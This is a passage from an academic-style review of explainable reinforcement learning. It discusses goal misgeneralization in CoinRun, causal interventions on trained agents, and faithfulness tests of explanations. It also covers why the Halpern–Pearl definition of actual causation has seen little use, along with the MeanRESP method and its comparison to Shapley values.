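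The coin seems to have had little or no influence on the agent. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin and found no significant difference. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. But Langosco and colleagues' agent ran to the end without getting the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

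The coin explanation can also be true. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. On a level from the original training set, one of these agents and the original agent would both run right and get the coin, and the expert's graph would give the same explanation for both.

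### Moving the reward and changing the floor

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) turns this sort of experiment into a general method. An analyst puts a trained agent in a simulator, writes down competing hypotheses as a causal model, and intervenes to find out which is right. The paper presents six case studies in small grid worlds, one of which is very close to the coin problem.

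An agent walks up a corridor that splits left and right, with a reward pill at the end of one branch. The floor is either grass or sand. In agent A's training, the pill was always on the left with one type of floor and on the right with the other. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both agents collect the pill almost every time in mazes like agent A's, so watching them there can't show whether they follow the pill or the floor.

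In the causal model, the pill's location and the floor can each affect which end the agent chooses. An unobserved common cause links the pill's location to the floor. To find the effect of the pill alone, Déletang and colleagues randomly switched its location while leaving the floor as it was, and calculated

$$P(\text{goes left} \mid do(\text{pill left})) = P(\text{goes left} \mid \text{pill left, grass})\,P(\text{grass}) + P(\text{goes left} \mid \text{pill left, sand})\,P(\text{sand}).$$

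This averages over both floors, weighting each by how often it occurs overall. Ordinary conditioning would weight each floor by how often it occurs when the pill is on the left, and so would count only the floor that normally goes with that position. They changed the floor in the same way, and estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

| Probability of going left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
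| When the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| When the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| When the analyst lays the floor that goes with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |

The results for going right are similar. Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill, so the explanation "It went left to get the pill" is true of B but false of A. Déletang and colleagues' text pairs sand with left and their table pairs grass with left, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

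Another of the case studies has a reward behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key that opens it. An agent trained only with closed doors picked up the key in over 99% of runs even when the door was open. An agent trained with both open and closed doors did so in about half of the runs with an open door. Anyone who saw an agent pick up the key would assume that it did so to open the door, but knowing what the key is for isn't enough to establish whether the agent responds to the door.

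The method depends on having the right hypothesis. The floor was easy to notice in such a small world, but Déletang and colleagues don't expect it to be so easy in general. They also say the work is labour-intensive and that it's unclear how to automate it. Their results describe what each agent tends to do, not what caused one particular choice.

### Fitting the explanation to the agent

The third premise of the objection fails if the causal model includes the agent. Druce and colleagues took this approach, learning a separate causal model whose causes are things a person can understand, such as the number of enemies, and whose effects are the agent's actions. They wanted to learn it from experiments in which they changed one aspect of the game and recorded the agent's response.

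Their first agent played Amidar about as well as a person. It seemed to dodge enemies by turning into a side street at the last moment. They expected that it would have gone straight on if the enemy hadn't been there, but its responses to such changes made no sense. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent rather than their method. They removed some or all of the enemies, moved the player, or marked parts of the board as already visited, and each time the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, which they compare to an actor leaving the room because the script says so.

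Druce and colleagues call such actions "fundamentally unexplainable". I think that goes too far, because the agent's network still computes each move from the screen, and we could look for the parts of the screen that caused a particular move. But finding them would barely help us predict the agent's next move, and the explanation "it was avoiding the enemy" would be false, however natural it looked.

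Fitting a model to the agent's behaviour without experiments is easier but less reliable. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that builds a graph from observations of an agent, with the probability of each action and of each change of state. A person lists desires that the agent might have, such as stopping at a stop sign. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire $d$ from state $s$ is then the probability that it will do so,

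$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\text{paths from } s \text{ to } d}\ \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The method can attribute a self-driving car's stop to a high intention to avoid collisions. But on the CoinRun training levels, it would also give the agent a high intention to get the coin. Even with randomly placed coins, an agent that mostly ignores them would score about 0.59 at the start of a level. Part of the problem, as Montese points out, is that the score mixes how much an agent favours an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. She proposes also calculating the highest score the agent could achieve if it chose every action to reach that outcome. The gap between the two scores would reveal the CoinRun agent's indifference to the coin on the random levels, but not on the training levels, where there would be no gap.

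### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

A false explanation should eventually make a false prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases a test on this idea, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The result depends on which inputs count as related. For example, "it wants the coin" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour very well while the coin is in its usual place, but fails when the coin is moved.

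*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this kind to explanations written by language models. The researchers trained three policies for Crafter, an open-world game, with rewards that made one seek diamonds, one hoard items and one avoid attacking monsters. From each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the policy would do if some detail of the situation were different. The researchers then made each change and ran the policy. Explanations from a language model without tools scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of their predictions were correct. Giving the model standard explanation tools raised this to 17 or 18%.

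Their own method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims, tests doubtful ones by editing the situation and running the policy, and removes those that fail. This raised the figure to 46% overall, and from 13% to 54% for "why" questions. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running any tests left the figure at 18%. The predictions differ from one explanation to another, so the test may be easier for explanations that make only simple claims. Still, the comparison shows that fluency has little to do with faithfulness.

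FAX applies the but-for test, treating a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged. This catches false explanations, but in the drone's case it would also reject both the storm and the low battery as reasons for today's route, even though both are true reasons.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more common check, in which researchers remove whatever is critical according to an explanation and measure how far the agent's performance falls. This check also needs care, because removing the coin from CoinRun would reduce the agent's reward to zero even though the agent would keep running right exactly as before.

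No test of behaviour can separate two policies that always behave alike, such as the two versions of the drone's network that differ only in whether they check the battery during a storm. For this reason, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robots that write out their reasoning before acting, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. We can judge behavioural faithfulness from the reasoning and actions we observe. The written reasoning is mechanistically faithful only if it is one of the steps by which the policy arrives at its action, and establishing that requires interventions on the computation.

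### What users need, and what they believe

Perhaps many users don't need to know how the policy works. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), explanations from a learned model of the environment made users more satisfied and more trusting, and reduced the mental effort of working out why an agent had failed. However, satisfaction and trust are poor evidence that an explanation is true of the agent, since a convincing false explanation could increase both.

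Beckers separates explanations of a model from explanations that guide action in the world, and his loan example shows that the second kind doesn't follow from the first. People with a lot of savings tend to rent a safety deposit box, so a model might learn to predict a loan for anyone who has one. Having a box would then explain the model's prediction, but renting one to get a loan would be bad advice, because the bank looks at income and savings. To advise an applicant, we need a causal model of the bank. Beckers also requires this causal model to agree with the learned model about every observation. But agent A's behaviour fits "it follows the pill" in every training maze, so such agreement isn't enough to make a domain model true of the agent.

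Users who get no explanation will make one up. Druce and colleagues had people defend a base in StarCraft II with two groups of marines, one of which they could hand over to a trained agent. The researchers had planted faults in the agent. For example, it walked towards the enemies without attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. The participants had played the game for 50 to 100 hours and tended to describe the agent as they would a person. One said it was "scared of the big enemies." Some understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

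The explanations, drawn from the causal model of the agent's actions, improved both people's understanding of the agent and their results in the game. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Participants learned when to use the agent, and some drew enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the fault wouldn't occur. They couldn't have learned to do that from an account of how StarCraft works. For these users, knowing what the agent responded to was more useful than a plausible reason for its actions.

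### Is explanation just causality?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He says there is a correct answer to compare explanations with, the true causal model of the system, but that the field has hardly tried to find it. Researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of such an answer. Karimi sorts explanation into six questions. Two are about where the data came from, two are about how a model turns inputs into outputs, and two are about why it made a certain decision and when it would have decided differently.

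Karimi then gives two theorems. The first is that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, because it determines what we would observe, what interventions would do and what would have happened otherwise. The second is that the true model is necessary, since any other model gives at least one wrong answer. The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it follows almost immediately from his definition of a correct answer as one that matches the true model and his assumption that any two different models disagree on at least one of the questions. He presents the result as an ideal to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics, and accepts that feature scores and saliency maps may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns.

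Karimi's scheme separates the causal model of the world from the causal model of the network, which helps address the objection to domain explanations. The coin explanation uses a model of the game to answer a question about the agent.

Some critics reject the comparison with causal explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects that researchers treat a network's internals as if they explained its outputs the way a scientific theory explains a fact, when such systems rely on frequency patterns and probabilities. But a network that has learned frequencies is still a mechanism, and changing its input or internals changes what it does. Karimi discusses a different criticism, that structural causal models are a poor match for how people think. People reason about objects and forces, and ask what would have happened if a reasonable person had been driving, a question that is hard to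 express by setting a variable to a value. He hopes models with several levels of abstraction will help, but grants that explanation may need other tools.

I think a stronger objection is that we already have the exact causal model of any network we can run, because its layers and settings are a set of equations. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, review 51 publications and find among them the idea that access to a system's causal model is an explanation. If that were right, the drone's operator would have had her explanation from the start. Karimi agrees that a perfect model at the level of pixels would not help until somebody translated it into concepts people use.

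Even a perfect translation would not be enough to identify the causes of a decision. Suppose the operator learned the rule $D = S \lor B$, and so knew the drone's choice in all four combinations of storm and battery. She could then answer every "what if" question about the weather and the battery, which is all that Karimi's standard requires for explaining a decision. But she would still need a definition of a cause to say which of today's conditions caused the longer route.

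## Why explanation methods and actual causation have stayed apart

Halpern and Pearl published the first version of their definition of actual causation in 2001, long before most research on explaining learned agents. According to Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023), few XRL studies existed before 2017. Very few of the researchers who then built the field used the definition, although it was already available.

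### How separate the two literatures are

Bekkemoen reviewed 189 XRL studies and ten earlier reviews, and sorted the methods by how far the explanation is built into the agent and by how it reaches the user. Neither criterion concerns causes. The search combined "reinforcement learning" with terms such as "explanation", "interpretable", "transparent" and "black box", but not "cause". Saulières used a similar list. Such a search finds papers presented as work on explanation. It would miss *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, by Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, because the only one of these terms in its title or abstract is "reinforcement learning".

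Dorsch and Moll (2025) used a framework of reasons, confidence and counterfactuals, drawn from research on classifiers and similar models, to review work from 2017 to 2025. An earlier survey by Dazeley and colleagues organised explainable reinforcement learning around a theory of causal explanation, but it took the theory from psychologists who study how people explain behaviour.

Carloni and colleagues write that research on causality and research on explainable AI "have developed as separate fields". The two fields even use the word "counterfactual" differently. In explainable AI it usually means the smallest change that alters an output, while in causal theory it usually means what would have happened in a particular case.

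*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) surveyed explanation in symbolic AI. It covered causal methods and reinforcement learning in consecutive sections, and discussed the StarCraft work of Madumal and colleagues in both. Halpern and Pearl had published a formal definition of actual causation 19 years earlier, but the survey mentioned it only in a closing remark, as an example of the more nuanced kinds of causality that researchers were "still far from formalizing".

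The separation is only partial. Miller built on the definition, and *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* applied it to policies. Some reinforcement-learning researchers worked on the same problem under other names. Chuck and colleagues list "local causality", "interactions" and "controllability" as terms these researchers have used for what affected what in a particular situation. They mostly relied on rules of thumb, such as how close two objects were. Baier and colleagues studied causes in Markov decision processes, the same formalism that describes learned agents, and *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites their work.

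Researchers could have had at least seven reasons for leaving actual causation alone.

### Policies have no named variables

Halpern and Pearl's definition applies to a causal model, and a trained policy doesn't come with a causal model whose variables are terms that people use. Suppose the drone had no weather report and had to judge the weather from a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels. Its network would have 10,000 inputs, none of which would be "storm". We could look for a set of pixels that would change the route if we altered them, but the set might contain 3,000 pixels, and the operator could do little with such a list.

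Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, remark that the equations for a problem are typically obvious, but the choice of variables may not be. They have in mind stories like the one about Suzy and Billy. The contrast is even sharper for a network, because we have its exact equations but they don't determine which variables to choose.

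The search method of Reyd and colleagues works without equations for the world, so the lack of them is less of a problem than it seems. The method does need a list of variables, and a simulator or physical system that can show whether a change would have prevented the outcome.

A lack of named variables may explain why researchers who make saliency maps ignored actual causation, but it can't explain why those who draw causal graphs did, since they had a list of such variables. Madumal and colleagues even quoted a shortened form of the definition of actual causation, but didn't look for actual causes. Zhang and colleagues used their experts' variables to estimate average effects instead.

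### Many questions are about general tendencies

Most XRL research serves people who need to know how an agent behaves in general, such as an engineer deciding whether a drone is safe to fly in winter. She doesn't need to know what caused one choice it made in June. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of actions. Researchers who explain policies need type-level claims, so they had no reason to use a theory of single events.

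The remaining 90 works explain single actions. Reyd and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP (based on Shapley values), the most popular ways of scoring inputs, also explain one prediction at a time. So many researchers have tried to explain single events, but they have done it by giving each input a score.

The low number for sequences is more surprising, since people naturally ask what caused an accident. Saulières suspects that it is due to the influence of earlier work on classifiers, where most methods explain either one decision or the whole model.

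Changing one input at a time will find but-for causes, which Halpern describes as arguably the most common kind, so a designer could also argue that such simple tests are usually enough. But redundancy may be common in learned agents. Engineers add backups on purpose, like the car's monitor, and an agent that has learned to avoid several dangers can easily have more than one sufficient reason to act cautiously.

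### Policies and worlds are random

Khan and colleagues note that most research on finding causes has assumed a deterministic world. Learned agents often choose at random, and when they do, a but-for question may have no definite answer.

Suppose a different drone takes the longer route with probability 0.7 in a storm and 0.2 in clear weather. Today there was a storm and it took the longer route. Would it have done so in clear weather? If its program draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes the longer route when the number is below the relevant probability, today's number was below 0.7. In clear weather it would have had to be below 0.2. The storm therefore made the difference with probability

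$$\frac{0.7-0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.71.$$

If the program would have drawn a separate number in clear weather, the answer is 0.8 instead. As with the patient who could have had a different treatment, we can't determine from observation alone which figure is right.

But somebody can read the program and its log. If today's number was 0.5 and the first program is the right one, the storm was a cause. We have no such record of gusts of wind, so we may have to settle for a probability or for Khan and colleagues' distinction between possible and certain causes.

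Randomness also didn't stop XRL researchers from using counterfactuals. Tsirtsis and colleagues made an assumption about how chance works so that they could replay episodes with different actions. Someone looking for actual causes could have made the same assumption.

### Too many variables and too many causes

A ten-minute flight with one decision per second has 600 steps. If each step has 20 state variables and one action, a model of the flight has 12,600 variables, many of which may count as causes.

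Chuck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that pushes a block along a line. The robot is at position 49, the block is at 50, and an obstacle is behind them at 20. The robot moves two units to the right and pushes the block to 52. The obstacle played no part in this, but its position counts as a cause because the block wouldn't have reached 52 if the obstacle had been directly in front of it. By the same reasoning, the obstacle's position would be a cause even if it were 3 million metres away, and so would the position of every other object in the room. A normality ranking could exclude these cases, but Chuck and colleagues consider it impractical to write one by hand for a large world with continuous positions. They propose a narrower definition of a cause instead.

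The obstacle also passes the plain but-for test, so the problem extends beyond Halpern and Pearl's definition to any method that lets an input take every possible value. A saliency map avoids it only because blurring a region is a small change. With any method, someone has to decide which alternatives are worth considering.

The number of variables also matters less for some questions than for others. If a policy has no memory, its choice depends only on its current inputs, and we can ignore the other 599 steps. We need the whole episode only to explain an outcome, such as a late parcel. Size makes type-level methods harder too. Zhang and colleagues say that learning and displaying a causal graph with hundreds of variables remains challenging.

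### Checking a cause is hard

Reyd and colleagues think the main obstacle to using actual causes in explainable AI is that they are hard to find and that the task of finding them has received too little attention. There are precise results about how hard it is to check whether something is a cause. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known algorithm solves them in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Problems in the class $\Sigma_2^P$ can be harder, because even checking a proposed solution may involve a search.

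| Version | Is this one event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if all variables are binary, otherwise $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Never, if the set has more than one event |
| 2005 | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $D_2^P$-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | $D_1^P$-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the 2001 version, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues those for 2005, and Halpern those for 2015. The $D$ classes combine two tasks, finding a contingency under which the effect depends on the set and showing that no smaller set would do. The 2005 version is harder than the 2015 one because its part (b) adds a check on the contingency.

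Halpern's proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Take any logical formula $\psi$ with variables $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, and build the model

$$X_0 = U, \qquad X_i = X_0, \qquad Y = X_0 \land \psi.$$

Suppose $U=0$, so that every variable is 0. To test whether $X_0=0$ is a cause of $Y=0$, we set $X_0$ to 1. Each $X_i$ then also becomes 1, unless we hold it at its actual value of 0. So $X_0=0$ is a cause exactly when some choice of which variables to hold makes $\psi$ true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

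An exhaustive search for causes takes much longer when a policy has more inputs or when the inputs affect one another. A policy with 20 binary inputs has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ non-empty sets of inputs. If the inputs don't affect one another and the model contains nothing else except the action, we can test each set under the 2015 version by running the policy once with those inputs changed. At 10,000 runs per second, this takes less than two minutes. If the 20 inputs do affect one another, each can be part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left alone. That gives about $3^{20}$, or 3.5 billion, combinations, which would take four days at the same rate. With 40 inputs that don't affect one another, the search would take about three and a half years.

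However, few people want an explanation with 15 parts. With 20 independent inputs there are only 1,350 sets of up to three inputs, and with 40 there are 10,700. Either search would take about a second and find every cause of that size.

Checking a cause is also easier in some kinds of model than in the general case. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) deals with the diagrams that safety engineers use to show how component failures combine to make a system fail. In these models, checking a cause takes polynomial time under the 2015 version but remains NP-complete under the other two. The 2015 result makes sense if repairing one component never breaks another. We can then repair everything in the candidate set and see whether the system still fails. If it no longer fails, we put the failures back one at a time to check that each repair was needed. The drone's rule has this form, but many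 policies won't.

Shapley values are the best evidence that computational difficulty need not deter researchers. Exact values take a lot of computation, so researchers approximated them, and Reyd and colleagues have now developed approximate methods for actual causes too.

### There is no agreed definition

An engineer who wants to report causes has to choose a definition, and the choice can change the report. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. In the case he considers, the first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The first switch seems irrelevant, but it is a cause under the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, because if the second switch had been at 1, the lamp would have lit with the first switch at 1 but not with it at 0. Under the 2015 version, the first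 switch isn't a cause. If the switches were three sensors on a robot, the engineer's choice of version would determine whether her report mentioned the first sensor.

The 2015 version isn't always better. In an example about a vote, it leaves out a voter whom Halpern himself would count as a cause, unless we add variables for how the group reached its decision. The logical tradition hasn't settled on a definition either. After Soutchanski found problems in earlier accounts, he and Batusov proposed the definition based on achievement causes. Liu and Belle then asked whether counterfactuals alone would be enough, and proposed another.

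These disagreements are narrower than they look. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions. An engineer who reports only the parts of 2015 causes will therefore never name something that isn't a cause under the earlier versions, though she may leave out something that is.

Engineers have also used the definitions without waiting for agreement. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues mention research on finding which part of a program caused it to violate its specification, in which the 2005 version of the definition gave more intuitive results than the 2001 version. XRL researchers, too, are used to working without agreed definitions. They produce explanations even though, according to Bekkemoen, the technical definition of an explanation "remains elusive".

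### Evaluations don't reward finding the right cause

Researchers who test explanations on people usually measure how satisfied the people are or how well they can predict what the agent will do. Gyevnár et al. and Zhang et al. both used such measures.

If the operator hears only that her drone took the longer route because of the storm, she might conclude that it takes the longer route whenever there is a storm and the short route otherwise. With storms on 20% of flights and low batteries on 10%, she would be wrong only when the battery was low and there was no storm, which is on 8% of flights. She would therefore predict the route correctly 92% of the time despite missing half of the cause. A better explanation could add at most eight percentage points to her accuracy, and she might find it less satisfying because it is longer.

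A better choice of test flights would fix this, just as moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent. If half the flights had a low battery and no storm, she would get all of those wrong.

User studies can explain only part of the neglect of causes, because only 55 of the 238 works that Saulières counts as XRL proper included one. Other measures in the survey do not test for causes either. One set of four covers the performance lost in a simplified copy of the agent, the copy's simplicity, the number of elements in the explanation and the explanation's stability. An explanation could do well on all four without naming a cause. A list of ten requirements by Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim comes closer to testing for them, because it requires that an explanation contain nothing superfluous, much like Halpern and Pearl's condition AC3.

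To reward explanation methods directly for identifying the correct cause, researchers need test cases in which they already know the cause. Simulators can provide some of these, since they can record which objects touched.

### Principle, cost and habit

The original drone example tests these reasons because it removes most of the technical difficulties. Its two inputs have names, its rule involves no chance, and its choice takes a single step. Running the network on all four combinations of storm and battery is enough to find the cause under the 2015 version. Yet neither changing one input at a time nor calculating Shapley values identifies it, and most counterfactual methods don't search in a way that would. Standard methods miss the cause in this easy case because their designers were trying to produce something else, not because the cause is hard to find.

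Habit therefore seems to explain most of the separation so far. XRL researchers inherited their questions and scores from work on classifiers, and they search for related work using terms that leave out causes. The focus on general tendencies is only partly habit, since many users need to know about the whole policy.

Actual causation is difficult to apply to learned agents because it takes computation, episodes are long, and researchers must record random draws. Researchers have accepted similar difficulties in using Shapley values and replaying episodes. The lack of an agreed definition is another difficulty, but a fairly small one for anyone willing to state which definition they used. These difficulties will matter more as people move from examples like the drone to agents with thousands of inputs.

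Three difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power. Someone has to choose the variables, someone has to decide which alternatives to take seriously, and some chance events in the physical world leave no trace. The first two also affect XRL methods that don't mention causes, because blurring part of an image or filling in an "unknown" input involves both choices.

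## Finding the actual causes of an agent's choices and their outcomes

Several research groups have applied formal definitions of an actual cause to agents despite these difficulties. Some look for the causes of a choice, such as the drone's choice of the longer route, and others for the causes of an outcome, such as a late parcel. Choices are easier to analyse because they depend only on the policy and its inputs, and anyone who has the network can rerun it with different inputs.

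*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed method for finding the actual causes of an agent's choices. The method extends their earlier work in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*.

### Two causal models of a decision

The event that they explain is that a policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ and doesn't pick some other action $a'$:

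$$\varphi = \langle [\pi(s)=a],\ [\pi(s)=a'] \rangle = \langle \text{True},\ \text{False} \rangle.$$

If the policy assigns one action to each state, the second part adds nothing. Their main algorithm then counts any different action as a change, so a user gets the same causes whichever foil she has in mind. Halpern and Pearl's contrastive version would count only changes that lead to $a'$. The drone has two routes, so the difference wouldn't affect its operator, but it could matter for a car that can brake, speed up or change lanes.

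Nashed and colleagues use two causal models, depending on what the explanation should mention. In one, the variables are the features of the state, such as the weather and the battery. The features determine which state the agent is in, and the policy determines the action in that state. Rewards and everything else go into the context. This model works for any fixed policy, including a neural network, because it needs only the policy's action in each state.

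The other model describes how a planner works out its policy. Its variables are the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the values of states. Its equations are those of value iteration, a standard way to calculate the best policy:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If we change a reward, these equations give new values and perhaps a new action, so a reward can be an actual cause of a choice. But this works only when somebody knows the whole decision model and the agent chooses by solving it. A trained network doesn't recalculate anything when we change a reward, because rewards affected it only during training. Nashed and colleagues accept that such questions can't usefully be put to a neural network, so the drone's operator would have to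 use the model of state features.

To find causes, they arrange the variables in a layered graph, with the candidate causes in the top layer, the event in the bottom layer, and every arrow running from one layer to the next. The model of state features has three layers, for features, states and actions. In the planning model, each additional layer covers one more step into the future, since the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The exact algorithm can first discard any variable with no path to the event. It then starts from the event, finds its possible causes in the layer above, and looks for the causes of those.

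The results for the planning model are exact only if the task has a fixed number of steps and we round rewards and probabilities to a limited list of values. In a task with no fixed end, the values of states can depend on one another in a circle. In that case, Nashed and colleagues ignore everything beyond a chosen number of steps and delete the arrows that don't fit the layers, which makes the answer approximate. Even a short task can have too many variables to search, but they often depend on a simple rule. For example, if a robot is equally likely to slip everywhere on a grid, we can vary the single probability of slipping instead of each transition.

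### MeanRESP

The exact algorithm is too slow for most purposes, so Nashed and colleagues mainly use a simpler one called MeanRESP, which finds causes and scores them at the same time. It works with the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition but not with the 2015 version. Under the 2005 version it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of variables $X$ to test, and a number $\beta$ of other variables to use as a contingency, starting with 0.
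2. Try every combination of values for every group of $\beta$ other variables. Keep a combination only if the action stays the same while $X$ has its actual value, even when we impose just part of the combination.
3. For each combination kept, find the share of $X$'s possible values that would change the action. Add up these shares to get $\sigma$.
4. Calculate the score
$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{t\,(1+\beta)},$$
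where $t$ is the number of combinations tried. If $\rho$ is above 0, then $X$ is a cause. Otherwise, raise $\beta$ by 1 and repeat.

Nashed and colleagues call any set that scores above 0 a weak cause. It satisfies every part of the definition except perhaps minimality, which a separate check can establish.

For the drone, removing the storm alone does not change the route, so MeanRESP goes to $\beta=1$ and tests the storm with both a low battery and a full one. The storm makes a difference only when the battery is full, and one of its two possible values then changes the route. So $\sigma=1/2$, $t=2$ and the storm scores 1/8. If the rule had required both a storm and a low battery, the storm would have made a difference without any contingency and scored 1/2.

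The score therefore distinguishes the two rules, while the 2005 version's verdict does not, since the storm is a cause under either rule. Shapley values were one half in both cases. However, users in Nashed and colleagues' studies saw only a sentence with the word "because" and a list of causes. Under either rule, the operator would read that the drone took the longer route because there was a storm and the battery was low. She would also need the scores to learn which rule the drone follows.

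Nashed and colleagues illustrate their framework with a robot on a grid that has several goals, a place for repairs and some hazards. The robot knows its location, the time left before it breaks down and what kind of place it is in. It turns left when it has two steps left before it would break down. The remaining time scores highest as a cause of this turn (0.85), followed by the robot's location (0.68) and its being in a normal place (0.60). If the robot had headed straight for the nearby goal, it would have broken down on the way.

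The planning model produces a different kind of answer for the same robot. When a repair subtracts 1 point, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of a left turn. When a repair adds 2 points instead, only one of them is, because the robot does better by repairing itself repeatedly and never goes on to the other goal. Nashed and colleagues point out that causes like these can reveal a badly chosen reward.

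For larger problems, MeanRESP can sample candidate sets, contingencies and values instead of trying them all. Sampling never produces a false weak cause, because a set scores above 0 only if the algorithm has found a contingency that satisfies the definition. It can miss a cause with score $\rho$, with a probability of at most about $(1-\rho)^n$ after $n$ samples. For a cause that scores 0.1, the probability is at most about 0.5% after 50 samples. In tests on Lunar Lander, the exact version's running time grew steeply with the number of features and possible values, while the sampled version remained practical.

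### Comparison with Shapley values

Nashed and colleagues calculated both these scores and Shapley values for 60 states in each of four environments to see how far the two differ. For Lunar Lander and a highway-driving task, they trained neural networks by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate $Q$ values. For Taxi and Blackjack, they calculated the policies by value iteration. The table shows the average correlation between the scores from each pair of methods.

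| Environment | Policy | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2001 version and Shapley | 2005 version and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Trained network | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Lunar Lander | Trained network | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Taxi | Calculated | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Blackjack | Calculated | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In Lunar Lander and Taxi, the two versions of the definition agreed with each other less than the 2001 version agreed with Shapley values. So an engineer's choice of version can matter as much as the decision to look for actual causes. The lists of each method's highest-scoring variables differ by roughly 10 to 20%. The comparison doesn't show which list is right, because nobody knew the true causes of these networks' choices.

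The scores are related because sampling estimates them in almost the same way. If MeanRESP draws contingencies of every size equally often, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varphi(x_p)}{1+\beta}\,\bigl(\varphi(x_p)-\varphi(x_m)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\varphi(x_p)$ is 1 if the agent takes the same action under the contingency alone, and $\varphi(x_m)$ is 1 if it still does when we also change $X$. Without the fraction, this is a standard estimate of the Shapley value. Responsibility gives less weight to contingencies that change many variables, and none to those that change the action by themselves.

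A variable's Shapley value can be lower than its responsibility if the variable can either promote or prevent the agent's choice, depending on the other variables, although Nashed and colleagues conclude that it is always at least as high. Suppose a machine runs when exactly one of two switches is on, and today only the first is on. If we draw every setting with equal probability, the first switch has a Shapley value of 1/4, but the formula above gives it a responsibility of 5/16. When the second switch is also on, turning the first one off would start the machine. The Shapley value subtracts this case, while responsibility counts it as zero.

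### Two studies with users

Nashed and colleagues also ran what they believe are the largest user studies of explanations for Markov decision processes. In one, 189 people each watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip they ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Three came from earlier methods, which used rules of thumb to select a state feature, a reward or a transition probability. The other four came from the new framework, one for each of these kinds of information and one that mentioned likely future states. People ranked them in this order:

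1. State features and future states from the new framework, tied
2. State features from an earlier method
3. Rewards and transition probabilities from the new framework, tied
4. Rewards from an earlier method
5. Transition probabilities from an earlier method

For each kind of information that both sides used, people preferred the new framework's explanation. Nashed and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people prefer explanations based on causes. But an earlier method that mentioned state features beat the causal explanations that mentioned rewards or transitions, so the kind of information also mattered a great deal. And the explanations from future states, which shared first place, didn't use the definition of a cause. To select them, Nashed and colleagues used a heuristic measure of a future state's influence,

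$$I(s,s') = \frac{\lvert V^{\pi}(s')\,T(s,\pi(s),s') \rvert}{\lvert V^{\pi}(s) \rvert},$$

which is roughly the share of the present state's value that comes from $s'$.

Completeness may also have helped. An earlier method explained one move to the right by saying only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was two seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. Most people would probably prefer the longer explanation, but the study didn't measure whether it helped readers predict what the car would do.

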